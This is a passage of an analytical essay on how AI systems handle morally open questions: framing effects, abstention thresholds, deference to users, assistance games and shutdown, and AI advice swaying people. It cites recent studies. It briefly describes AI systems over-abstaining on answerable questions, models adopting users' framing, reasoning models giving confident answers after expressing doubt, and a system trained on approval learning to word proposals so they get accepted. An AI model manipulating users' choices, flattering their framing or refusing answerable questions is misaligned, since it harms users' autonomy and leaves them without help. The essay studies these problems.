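Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent and large positive numbers approach 100 percent. The size of the conflict is the gap between selling's gains on the two considerations, counting a loss as a negative gain.

Suppose selling is better by 1 for her daughter's health and worse by 1 for the promise. If her typical weight on health is 0.52, the lead is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If her weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, the denominator is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, and she says "sell" about 66 percent of the time. If selling were better by 1 on both considerations, they wouldn't conflict and she would say "sell" every time. An algorithm that assumes one exact value for each option would count some of her answers in the first case as mistakes, although her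 values don't settle the question.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of alignment are "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. This conclusion goes further than the proof, which shows how forced answers can mislead an algorithm but not how often they do so in practice. The formula also suggests that an algorithm could partly correct the problem, without changes to the survey, by allowing answers to vary more when the considerations conflict.

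There are reasonable arguments for forcing a choice. People may overuse an option that lets them avoid a hard decision. A hospital has to give the kidney to someone. The first study by McElfresh and colleagues suggests that many people who would flip a coin have a leaning that a forced choice can reveal. In their second study, people put similar relative weights on age, drinking and dependents whether or not they could flip a coin. And if Flanigan and Si's simulations are a fair guide, forcing a choice does little harm on average.

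Forced answers are therefore defensible for a system that only has to make good choices on average, but they don't reliably show which cases are open. A survey can let people answer "undecided" and then ask which option they would choose if they had to. If the woman answers "undecided" under both wordings but leans toward selling the house under one and keeping it under the other, the trainer has good reason not to treat either leaning as her verdict.

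### Steadier verdicts that aren't better

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, offer evidence that a system can give the same verdict in every order without having learned to judge well. They trained a small language model from Google's Gemma family to argue about 156 moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt and compared every pair twice, once in each order. The training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the training scored the pair as a tie in a Rao-Kupper model of paired comparisons.

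They then tested the model on other material:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous cases that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Cases where the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Fables matched with the correct moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

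Order flips fell by more than half, but the model accepted users' framing more often and did slightly worse on the fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise available, the one in the user's message. Four carefully chosen examples in the prompt had a similar effect on the untrained model, reducing order flips to 2.1 percent but raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29 percent.

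The experiment also shows a problem with treating order flips as ties. When the untrained model compared arguments written by people, its preference flipped on 35 percent of the pairs that human raters had scored almost equally and on 23 percent of the pairs where the raters strongly favored one argument. For a larger model, the figures were 17 and 3 percent. Many of the small model's flips therefore came from its own limitations, and scoring them as ties gave the wrong label to pairs on which people had a clear preference.

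The study covers one small model, with a single training run for each version of the method. The model itself produced the framing scores. Scores from a larger model in the same family also showed an increase, but nobody checked either set against human ratings. Still, one example is enough to show that consistency across orders can improve without better moral judgment. A trainer who gave the promise case a single label and tested the system only by shuffling the options could easily miss that it now agrees with whatever the user assumes. The test should also include messages that assume the sale is fine and messages that assume it is a betrayal.

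## Abstention: when an AI system should decline to give a verdict

Users will ask the finished system about cases like the promise case, whatever labels its trainer chooses. The system may do better to *abstain* (give no verdict) on some of them.

### The standard rule

The usual rule compares the cost of a mistake with the cost of not answering. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, which is somewhere between 0 and 1. If the system has a chance p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. So it should answer only when 1 − p is no more than c, which means:

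p ≥ 1 − c

If c is 0.25, one wrong answer is as bad as four abstentions, and the system should answer only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right.

Suppose a system has learned to reproduce the woman's answers to the promise case, and treats the probability of each answer as its chance of being right. A user who mentions the operation first gets "permissible", which has a probability of 90 percent, and a user who mentions the promise first gets "wrong", which has a probability of 80 percent. Both are above the threshold, so the system never abstains on this case, although it gives opposite verdicts on the same facts. It always abstains on the diary case, where wording makes no difference, because neither verdict has a probability above 55 percent.

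If there is a right verdict on the sale, only one of those two users gets it. When the two wordings are equally common, the system is right half the time, whichever verdict is right. Its average loss is then 0.5, twice the loss from always abstaining.

Lowering c doesn't solve the problem. At c = 0.15 the threshold is 85 percent, so the system answers users who open with the operation and abstains for the rest. Below c = 0.1 it abstains for everyone, but also abstains on other cases where it is 89 percent confident in every wording.

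The rule's arithmetic is fine, but the system applied it to the 90 percent chance that the woman *says* "permissible" under wording A, when it should have used the chance that the sale is permissible.

### Confident models that change their verdicts

Real models have a similar problem. The largest test is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. A separate model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault, producing 129,156 judgments.

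Small edits, such as changing the weather in the story, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts. That is about what repetition alone would produce, since giving a model the same prompt again changed its verdict 4 to 13 percent of the time. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed most often, 54 percent of the time, while verdicts that blamed only the other party changed 9 percent of the time.

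GPT-4.1 comes closest to the system in the promise case. It gave the same verdict three times out of three on 96.1 percent of the posts, but 17.2 percent of its verdicts changed with the point of view. If it had estimated its own reliability by answering the same question several times, the estimate would have been too high. Repetition is still useful, because the posts on which a model's answers varied were also the ones where rewriting was most likely to change its verdict, though the correlation was only moderate.

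The placement of the instructions had an even larger effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts on 100 unedited posts changed. The figure for all posts is probably lower, because the sample contained equal numbers of four types of verdict and so had an unusually large share of the unstable types.

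In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford an operation that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". The American commercial models (three versions of GPT-5, two of Claude 4.5, two of Grok 4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash) agreed with "He should rob the store" 40 percent of the time, but disagreed with "He should not rob the store" 98 percent of the time.

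The table shows the average for all the dilemmas, counting disagreement with "should not" as support for the action:

| Models | Support under "should" | Support under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| The eight American commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2, Qwen3-8B | 37% | 21% |
| Small versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 | 24% | 77% |

These figures exaggerate the instability. Human coders read 198 responses, including some to more complicated wordings, and found that 39 of the 102 that the table's method counts as support did not support the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action, and most of the others hedged or refused. Elkins and Chun used the coders' labels to estimate genuine support across all the models and got 34 percent under "should" and 26 percent under "should not". Much of the apparent reversal therefore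 came from forcing the models to agree or disagree, and from small models that misread the word "not".

### Testing other wordings before answering

A system can avoid the failure in the promise case by rewriting the question in several ways and answering every version before it replies to the user. This is easier with a model than with a person, because a model that answers each version in a fresh conversation has no access to its earlier answers.

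The system could then average its answers. In the promise case the average is 55 percent "permissible", which is below the 75 percent threshold, so the system abstains. But if four out of five wordings it tries open with the operation, the average is 76 percent and it answers "permissible".

Averaging can also produce a definite view that the model doesn't otherwise show. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all with step-by-step reasoning turned off, which of two wrongs was worse. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each set of questions covered all 21 possible pairs of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm and disloyalty.

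In 36 of 60 sets, the choices a model favored fitted a single ranking from worst to least bad. Coin flips would do this only about once in 400 sets, so the models weren't choosing at random. But models gave at least 90 percent probability to the choice that fitted the ranking on every pair in only 8 sets. When Wasson and colleagues swapped which wrong came first in each pair, the ranking changed, or the choices were inconsistent in a different way, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the swap moved physical harm from worst to second-least bad in Grok's ranking.

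They then averaged each model's choices over all its sets. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. The sets used different stories, so some variation between them may be reasonable, but a system given only the average couldn't detect it.

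A safer rule is to answer only if the same verdict reaches the threshold in every wording. The system would then abstain on the promise case even if only one wording opens with the promise and the rest open with the operation. But a long enough list of wordings will produce a disagreement by chance. If each rewrite had an independent 7.5 percent chance of changing the verdict, five rewrites would produce at least one change in about a third of cases. The real share would be lower because changes cluster in the hard cases. The system can repeat each wording, as a researcher would with a person, and ignore differences between wordings that are no larger than the differences between repetitions.

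Which rewrites a system tests matters more than how many. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 38 percent of the posts kept their verdicts through small edits but not through a change in point of view. A system that tested only synonyms and trivial details would have classed those verdicts as stable. For the promise case, the system should at least tell the story once from the father's side and once from the daughter's.

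A verdict that stays the same however the question is rewritten may still be a bad one. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the small Gemma model became more consistent across orders, but its judgments did not improve.

### When no verdict is right

The rule also works only if there is a right answer. On the error reading there is one, so "the chance of being right" makes sense even if nobody can estimate it well. But if the woman's values or morality leave the question of the sale open, what the rule requires depends on how we describe the case. If we say that neither verdict is right, the chance is zero and the system should always abstain. We could equally say that both verdicts are acceptable, in which case the chance of giving an acceptable one is 100 percent and the system should always answer.

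We could replace "right" with something the system can check, such as whether the woman would still accept the verdict after reading both wordings. If she would accept "permissible" only half the time, the system should abstain at c = 0.25, and nobody has to decide whether there is a moral fact about the sale. But we would also have to rethink the penalties, because the harm in giving her a verdict would now be that it presents an open question as settled, rather than that it is false.

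### Three things an abstention can mean

"I can't give you a verdict on this" could express any of three claims:

| Meaning | What might follow in the promise case | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system doesn't know | "I don't know how likely the operation is to work" | More facts or more careful thought would let the system answer reliably |
| The person's values don't settle the case | "What you care about supports both choices" | She would stand by one verdict in both wordings |
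| Morality doesn't settle the case | "There is no right answer here" | A convincing moral argument for one verdict |

Changes in the system's own answers support only the claim that it doesn't know. To claim that the user's values don't settle the case, it needs evidence about the user, such as how she responds when the operation becomes slightly more promising. A chatbot usually has only a message or two from her, in a single wording.

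The claim that morality leaves the case open is the most ambitious. As we saw with the imprecision reading, even people's changing judgments are weak evidence of moral indeterminacy, and a model's verdict changing when someone moves its instructions is even weaker evidence. A system that says "there is no right answer" also takes a side, because it contradicts a user who believes that deathbed promises are absolutely binding.

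"I don't know" is usually the claim a system can best defend, but it suggests that an answer exists and that someone better informed could find it. "I can't settle this, and I'm not sure anyone could" might be more accurate.

### Saying more than "I can't answer"

If the system only refuses, the user doesn't learn which of these claims it is making and gets no help with her decision. The system has at least three better options.

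It can give a *conditional answer*. If the woman's values leave only a middle range of cases open, the system can tell her that selling the house is justified if the operation is likely enough to succeed, and that keeping it is justified if the operation's chances are poor. A surgeon may be able to tell her which applies. A condition about her values, such as "Sell if your daughter's health matters more to you than your promise," is much less useful because it repeats the question she couldn't answer.

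The system can also set out the considerations on each side. This may point the woman to something she missed. In Druckman's experiments, framing effects also shrank sharply when people saw both frames. But a list that puts the daughter's health first may push the woman toward selling, as wording A does.

Or the system can say that its verdict depends on the wording. Only this reply tells the user about the instability, and the system can honestly give it only after testing other wordings. But the instability is in the system's judgment, and the user may have a firm view of the sale.

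These options work well together. A good reply to the promise case might say that selling is clearly justified if the operation has an 80 percent chance of success, that the choice is much closer at 50 percent, and that the system reached a different verdict when it retold the story from the father's side. That reply is longer than "permissible", but it gives the woman a fact to find out, the operation's chance of success, and a reason not to rely on a verdict that depends on how the story is told.

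### How often models decline

How often models abstain depends heavily on the format of the question. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models an unedited post with no instructions, 21 percent of the responses contained no verdict, compared with 2 percent or less when instructions asked for one. Without instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator also fell from 38 to 9 percent. These figures are approximate, because another model sorted the free-form replies into categories, and two people who did the same sorting agreed only 66 percent of the time.

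Models may not express indecision even when given a way to do so. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, using scenarios from McElfresh and colleagues in which people chose "flip a coin" about 30 percent of the time. The models almost never chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so most often, but still far less than people. The other models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and several versions of Gemini. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

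Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before training, none of these models expressed indecision. Afterward they often did, but more than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped.

The models had an almost impossible task because the prompts described the patients and not the person answering, so a model couldn't tell a decisive person from a hesitant one. If people flipped 30 percent of the time here too, a model that flipped at random would have misplaced 70 percent of its flips. The result suggests that a system can learn how often people are undecided without learning who is undecided about what.

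Nobody can be sure which moral cases a model ought to decline. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) avoided this problem in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* by using questions where logic determines whether an answer follows. They gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open model, OSS-120B, partial information about someone's preferences and asked what followed. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, then she prefers a to c. If she has said only that she prefers a to b and a to c, nothing follows about her preference between b and c.

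The models did much worse when no answer followed from the stated preferences, and in several settings they were almost never right. When they compared two bundles of goods that the preferences left unranked, all four nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They seldom mentioned making any assumption. In the promise case, a system would make a similar mistake if it assumed that health always outranks promises and presented the result as what the woman's values imply.

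*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the broadest test of abstention, evaluates 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and versions of Llama and Qwen, on 20 sets of questions. One set consists of moral dilemmas. Others contain questions that lack a crucial fact, such as how much of a drug to give a dog whose weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

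Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. On questions where a model should abstain, the two reasoning models they tested did so 24 percent less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happens because the training rewards correct answers to questions that always have one.

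Reasoning may make verdicts steadier. In Elkins and Chun's audit, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was less than half as sensitive to wording as the ordinary version. But steadiness helps little in an open case if the model is also less likely to label the case as open.

Studies can also miss abstentions. Elkins and Chun asked GPT-4o mini to sort responses into the same five categories as their human coders. It did nearly as well as a person on clear support and clear opposition, but it never used the categories for uncertainty and refusal. *AbstentionBench* also uses a model as judge, but the model decides only whether a response abstains, and it agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. The benchmark counts both a bare "I don't know" and a detailed partial answer as abstentions, so its scores don't show whether the reply was useful.

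The most recent models in these studies belong to the generation of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

### The cost of declining too often

A system that always abstained would never give an unfounded verdict, but nobody would have a reason to use it. Under the rule, the penalties for needless abstentions add up quickly. Suppose that 10 of every 100 moral questions are open and that the system would answer the other 90 correctly. Suppose also that any verdict on an open question counts as a mistake and that c is still 0.25. A system that answers all 100 questions then has a total penalty of 10.

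Another system recognizes 8 of the 10 open questions. Its penalty is 2 for the two it misses and 2 more for the eight abstentions. If it also declines 24 of the 90 settled questions, that adds 6, and its total penalty is also 10, so abstaining has gained nothing. If only 5 questions in 100 are open and it recognizes 4 of them, abstaining gains nothing once it declines just 12 of the 95 settled ones. A system therefore has to be more careful about treating a question as open when open questions are rarer.

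Hosseini and colleagues found this trade-off when they added "there is not enough information to decide" to a list of possible answers. The option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognize questions that had no answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to pick it even when the answer followed from the facts. Even without the option, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B tended to give up too early on one type of question, doing well when no answer followed from the facts but badly when one did.

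The results of Kirichenko and colleagues' *AbstentionBench* are more reassuring, because when models abstained, they were usually right to do so. But how often abstentions are right depends on the share of questions that are open. If a system declines 80 percent of open questions and 20 percent of settled ones, 80 percent of its abstentions are correct when half of all questions are open, but only 31 percent are correct when a tenth are open. A benchmark with many unanswerable questions can therefore make a model look more discerning than its users would find it.

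Some needless abstentions are also worse than others. A balanced list of considerations wastes a little of a man's time if he asks whether he may read his adult daughter's mail, but if he asks whether he may hit her, such a list suggests that the question is open. A single value of c can't capture this difference, so a system should need stronger evidence of instability before it declines to condemn something that nearly everyone condemns.

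### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That passage is about obeying instructions, not moral advice, but it shows a similar reluctance to settle moral questions for everyone.

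Anthropic emphasizes the model's own judgment more. *Claude new constitution*, Anthropic's summary of its constitution for Claude, says the company wants Claude to be a good and wise agent that handles real decisions with nuance, including under moral uncertainty. According to Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, which means presenting balanced perspectives without advocating one.

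Reticence of this kind suits questions that divide the public, such as abortion. But the promise case is a private choice about selling a house, and a user who asks about it probably wants advice. A model could give carefully balanced answers about abortion and still give one user the verdict that the sale is permissible and another that it is wrong. To catch that, the developer would have to test whether the model's verdicts change when the question is reworded, as well as check whether the topic is controversial.

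Anthropic and OpenAI have both made broader commitments that seem to favor telling users when a verdict depends on the wording. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, and it is hard to call a confident "permissible" honest if the system has just seen its answer change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the company won't allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy. That commitment is mainly about deliberate misuse, but a user whose decision depends on which sentence she happened to type first has also lost a little autonomy.

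## Deference: who decides when a person's values do not

A system with no good basis for a verdict can *defer*, which means leaving the decision to a person or a procedure. Suppose the woman now faces the promise case in her own life. The house is hers, she made the promise to her father, and the operation is for her daughter. The AI system that manages her affairs can sell the house, keep it, or ask her.

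Although asking her seems the most respectful choice, it doesn't really leave the decision to her, because the system has to word the question and her answer depends heavily on what it mentions first. She agrees to sell 90 percent of the time when it starts with the operation, but 20 percent of the time when it starts with the promise.

This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward a system when users approve its proposals, training will favor whichever wording wins approval, and the system may learn to mention the operation first whenever it proposes a sale.

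### What more questions would achieve

The system could ask her many times, in both wordings. What it gains depends on which reading is true.

If her answers vary because of measurement error, repeated questions can estimate her hidden value, but slowly. Ten answers in each wording would put her overall rate of "permissible" near 55 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so the system couldn't tell whether her true rate was above or below 50 percent. It would also still need an assumption about how each wording biases her answers.

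On the imprecision reading, repeating the same question is pointless, but the system can map her range by changing the facts. If her weight on the operation can still be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two considerations are equally large at a 50 percent chance of success, her values favor selling the house when that chance is above 75 percent and keeping it when the chance is below about 33 percent. The system can act on her values with some confidence outside those limits, but between them further questions won't uncover an answer.

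On the construction reading, she forms her view while answering the questions. Ariely and colleagues' students seemed to treat their response to an arbitrary first price as a precedent, and she may treat her first verdict the same way. Her answers would then become steadier as the system kept asking, which could easily look like progress toward her real view.

### Why a machine would ask

The best-known mathematical argument for deference comes from *assistance games*, which are models in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are. In a version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, summarized by Benavoli and colleagues, the machine can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to the person, who either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Leaving the decision to her is valuable because her choice carries information about her utility function.

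Suppose that selling would either gain the woman 4 points or cost her 6, and that the system thinks these equally likely (the numbers are invented). Keeping the house counts as zero. Selling without asking is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 6 = −1 on average. If the system asks, and she always knows what is best for her, she sells only when it benefits her:

value of asking = ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2

If a person is perfectly rational and asking her uses no time or other resources, a machine that asks her never does worse on average than one that acts without asking or does nothing. Asking can still be worthwhile if she sometimes errs. For example, if an action is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 6, and she makes a random mistake one time in five, asking is worth ½ × 0.8 × 4 − ½ × 0.2 × 6 = 1. But the machine has less reason to defer if it is very sure what she wants and thinks she chooses badly. Benavoli and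 colleagues prove that when the person is less than perfectly rational, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her preferences, which a system relying on a single best guess doesn't do.

In the promise case, the argument fails even if she has a hidden value. Every row of the earlier log-odds table predicts that she will say to sell 90 percent of the time when the operation comes first and 20 percent of the time when the promise does. Once the system knows those rates, another answer gives it no evidence about which row is true. Asking with the operation first then amounts to selling with a probability of 90 percent, which is worth 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. Asking with the promise first is worth −0.2. By this calculation, the system should keep the house without asking her.

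### What is left without a hidden value

If her values leave the case open, there is no unknown number for her choice to reveal. We can still calculate what asking is worth on each admissible weighting. At a weight of 0.6 on the operation, selling outright is worth 0.2. If the two wordings are equally common, asking her leads to a sale 55 percent of the time, so asking is worth 0.11. At a weight of 0.4, keeping the house is worth 0 and asking is worth −0.11. Asking is not better than the best outright choice on any admissible weighting.

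A machine may also stop deferring to a person for a bad reason. Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choices can make her look irrational, and in an assistance game that gives the machine less reason to defer to her. They propose letting the machine represent incomplete preferences. It would then stop wrongly treating her as irrational, but her next answer would be no more informative than before.

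The remaining reasons for asking her don't depend on information. The house is hers, so she has authority over it, and nobody may sell it without her consent. She would also be the one to break the promise or refuse her daughter the operation, so she bears the responsibility.

Benavoli and colleagues study a related problem, how to build a machine that lets people shut it down, and their approach suggests a formal way to represent authority. They give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, so no gain on the task can outweigh it. The owner's "Don't sell" could have the same status, and the system would then obey because she had said it, whether or not her words were evidence of her values.

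The wording problem is more serious when a person's answer counts as consent than when it is only evidence of her values. A system that uses the answer as evidence can ask a slanted question and correct for the slant afterward, but it can't correct consent this way. If she refused a sale, nobody would accept it on the grounds that a statistical adjustment for the wording implies she would have agreed.

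### Whether AI should make hard choices

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI "cannot, and should not, resolve" some choices. The argument starts from parity, Chang's fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. A utility function gives every option a score, so for any two options it either ranks one higher or makes them equal. Goodman concludes that if some options are on a par, both this model of rational choice and AI have limits.

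The "cannot" part is convincing for a system that maximizes a single utility function. But a system can use a range of weightings, find that neither option is better under all of them, and still pick an option. It would then have resolved the choice in the sense that the house would be sold or not.

The "should not" part has more support in Chang's theory. Chang (2017) holds that our reasons run out in hard choices, and that a person can then commit herself to one option, which gives her a new reason to choose it. A woman who commits herself to keeping her word makes the promise count for more in her life. Neither a system nor a friend can make that commitment for her. Still, she might not want to commit herself to anything. If she understands that the case is open and freely asks the system to pick, it is hard to see what would be wrong with that.

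Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices* also uses Chang's work to decide when to delegate. It bases the decision on the structure of the choice and the values involved, rather than on how much is at stake or whether the choice is personal. On that approach, a person might reasonably let a system calculate a drug dose, where the stakes are high but some answers are clearly better, and still decide for herself how to spend her holidays, though the stakes are low.

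### Decisions that affect many people

The woman has authority over her own house, but a hospital clerk has no similar right to allocate kidneys by her personal weighting of years of life against dependents. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) discusses systems that make public decisions like this one. It distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where the system has yet to learn something about what is expected of it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where there is no agreed standard for it to learn.

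Dobbe and colleagues describe three common responses and trace each to a different view of vagueness. Developers who assume a sharp boundary exists try to learn it from people's preferences. Critics who think values have no common measure often reject a system altogether. A third group, who think communities decide what words like "fair" mean, measures whether outcomes are equitable. Dobbe and colleagues consider each response incomplete. They want developers to work out the standard with the people it affects, make commitments to them about how the system will operate, and keep a channel for dissent so that people can challenge the standard as well as individual results.

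Deliberation can create a standard where none existed, which learning from preferences can't do. But wording and order can influence a group too, because someone drafts the agenda and someone speaks first. Dobbe and colleagues also apply parity to groups, which can hide the difference between indecision and disagreement. If committee members hold firm but opposite views about who should get a kidney, none of them faces a hard choice in Chang's sense, and they need a fair way to settle their dispute. In the case of the woman deciding whether to sell her house, a public process could set rules for how systems put such questions, but it has no standing to make the decision for her.

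### Separate choices that add up to a loss

People often make a decision in stages, and a frame can influence each stage separately. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, illustrates what can go wrong with the example of Alpha, a man who cares only about himself and is about to enter a machine. The man who comes out, called Omega, will be so altered that there is no fact about whether he is still Alpha. A broker offers to give Omega thousands of dollars if Alpha pays $100 now. Alpha should accept if he is Omega, and otherwise he should spend the $100 on a party.

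Under a rule called *Caprice*, Alpha may do anything that is best on at least one way of settling the open question, so he may invest. The broker then offers to return half the money if Alpha cancels. That is a good deal if Alpha isn't Omega, so canceling also looks permissible when considered by itself. But if Alpha invests and then cancels, he loses $50 whoever Omega is. If he made each choice by flipping a fair coin, he would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

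The same thing can happen to the woman. Suppose the system opens with the operation and she agrees to sell. A week later it tells her that she can still cancel, and this time it opens with the promise. Canceling carries a penalty, which she would pay from her savings for her daughter's care. The penalty does a tenth as much harm to her daughter's health as the operation would do good. Here are the balances, with w again standing for her weight on the operation:

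| Course of action | w = 0.4 | w = 0.45 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.58 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the house | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell and go ahead | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Sell, then cancel | −0.04 | −0.045 | −0.05 | −0.058 | −0.06 |

The first question leads her to use a weight of 0.58, so she sells, and the second leads her to use 0.45, so she cancels. Each choice is reasonable on a weighting she could accept. But together they leave her with no operation and less money, which is worse on every such weighting than keeping the house from the start.

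If she answers both questions at her usual rates, this happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the time. Choosing each question's wording at random lowers this only to about 25 percent.

Williams's solution is to keep track of which ways of settling the question are still open. Each action rules out those that would have made it wrong. When the woman agrees to sell, she rules out every weight below 0.5. Going ahead is better than canceling on all the remaining weights, so the second question now has only one acceptable answer.

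Her commitment doesn't bind her in all circumstances. If the surgeon reports that the chance of success has fallen from 50 to 20 percent, canceling is better at every weight from 0.5 to 0.6, so she should cancel.

Staying consistent with earlier judgments can itself produce an order effect. Williams imagines someone judging 99 borderline shades that run from red toward orange, with 100 possible places to draw the line. If she sees shade 91 alone, only 9 of those places make it red. But if she has already called the first 90 shades red, only 10 places remain, and 9 of them make shade 91 red. Consistency has raised her chance of calling it red from 9 to 90 percent. The model doesn't fit everything people do. Williams notes that people who finally switch to "not red" often go back and reclassify the last few shades too.

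Commitment protects the woman from the penalty, but if her first choice depended on a frame, it also locks in whatever the first wording produced. If the system opens with the operation, she will still sell 90 percent of the time, so the first question needs the most care.

### Whether an arbitrary choice should bind

The philosopher Sarah Moss gives a reason to doubt that earlier choices bind later ones. She writes about imprecise belief, but the point also applies to values. Someone in an imprecise state can identify with one precise view when she acts, and later change her mind and identify with another. Two choices that together lose money needn't be irrational if she really changed her mind between them.

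Moss's point is persuasive for a woman who spends the week thinking about her father and decides that she can't break her word. She then incurs the penalty because she changed her mind. The point is less persuasive if she cancels only because the system put the promise first, since she hasn't reconsidered anything. The system can help tell these cases apart by reminding her of her earlier choice and the penalty, and asking whether anything has changed. Even if she has done nothing irrational, a system that caused the loss by rewording its question has served her badly.

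Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, defends a stronger kind of commitment for moral cases. In his example, you said something to Mary at a party that is a borderline case of promising her your vote, and you now prefer Fred's policies. Williams thinks you have to make a judgment call, which he calls *mind-making*. You decide whether your words counted as a promise, and resolve to treat similar words the same way in future. The call has no basis, but anyone who says you got it wrong has to take a side on the same unsettled question.

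He admits that this should leave us uneasy, because the process that produced the judgment could just as easily have produced the opposite one. He concludes that a moral person avoids such judgments where she can by taking an option that is clearly permissible. A system should therefore look for such an option before it asks the woman to choose. If she can borrow against the house, she may be able to pay for the operation and keep her promise.

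### Coins and defaults

If she doesn't want to make the judgment herself, the system could toss a coin. Williams distinguishes choosing at random, where a person just picks an option, from choosing to let a coin decide. The coin toss is worth less than the better option at both weights. At a weight of 0.6 it is worth 0.1, compared with 0.2 for selling, and at 0.4 it is worth −0.1, compared with 0 for keeping the house.

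Adam Elga raised a similar problem for Williams's theory. Suppose the broker pays Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. Waiting seems obviously worthwhile, because it leaves all his options open. But if Alpha expects to choose at random afterward, he does better to decide now, whichever way the open question is settled. Williams thinks the advice to decide now is wrong. One reply he considers is that Alpha can decide now what he will do after the wait. The earlier calculation that counted against asking the woman has the same weakness, because it treats her answer as a random event even though she can think about the question and make a plan.

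A coin does have two advantages that the calculation leaves out. Wording cannot influence how it lands, and it gives two people with equal claims an equal chance. But the system should toss it once and keep to the result, because tossing again at each stage could lead to the same loss as before.

The developer could also publish a default in advance, such as "If your answer depends on the wording, the system will not sell." People can read the rule and object to it before it affects them, and nobody can adjust it to get a particular result. A default isn't neutral, though, even when it favors whatever is easier to undo. The woman can still sell her house next year, but her daughter may not be able to wait that long for the operation.

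### How AI advice changes moral answers

A system that returns a decision to a person will often add its own opinion. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Moscow experiment with 165 people that tested how much such opinions matter. Participants judged 18 trolley-type dilemmas. On 12 of them, the advice they heard went against a control group's usual answers. One group heard the advice from six actors posing as participants on a video call. The others heard it from what they believed was an AI system but was really recordings in a synthetic voice. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of reasons, such as minimizing harm.

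The researchers scored each group on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave only answers. The difference between the two AI groups was large (d = 0.80). Brief reasons therefore seem to have made the AI about as influential as a unanimous group of people.

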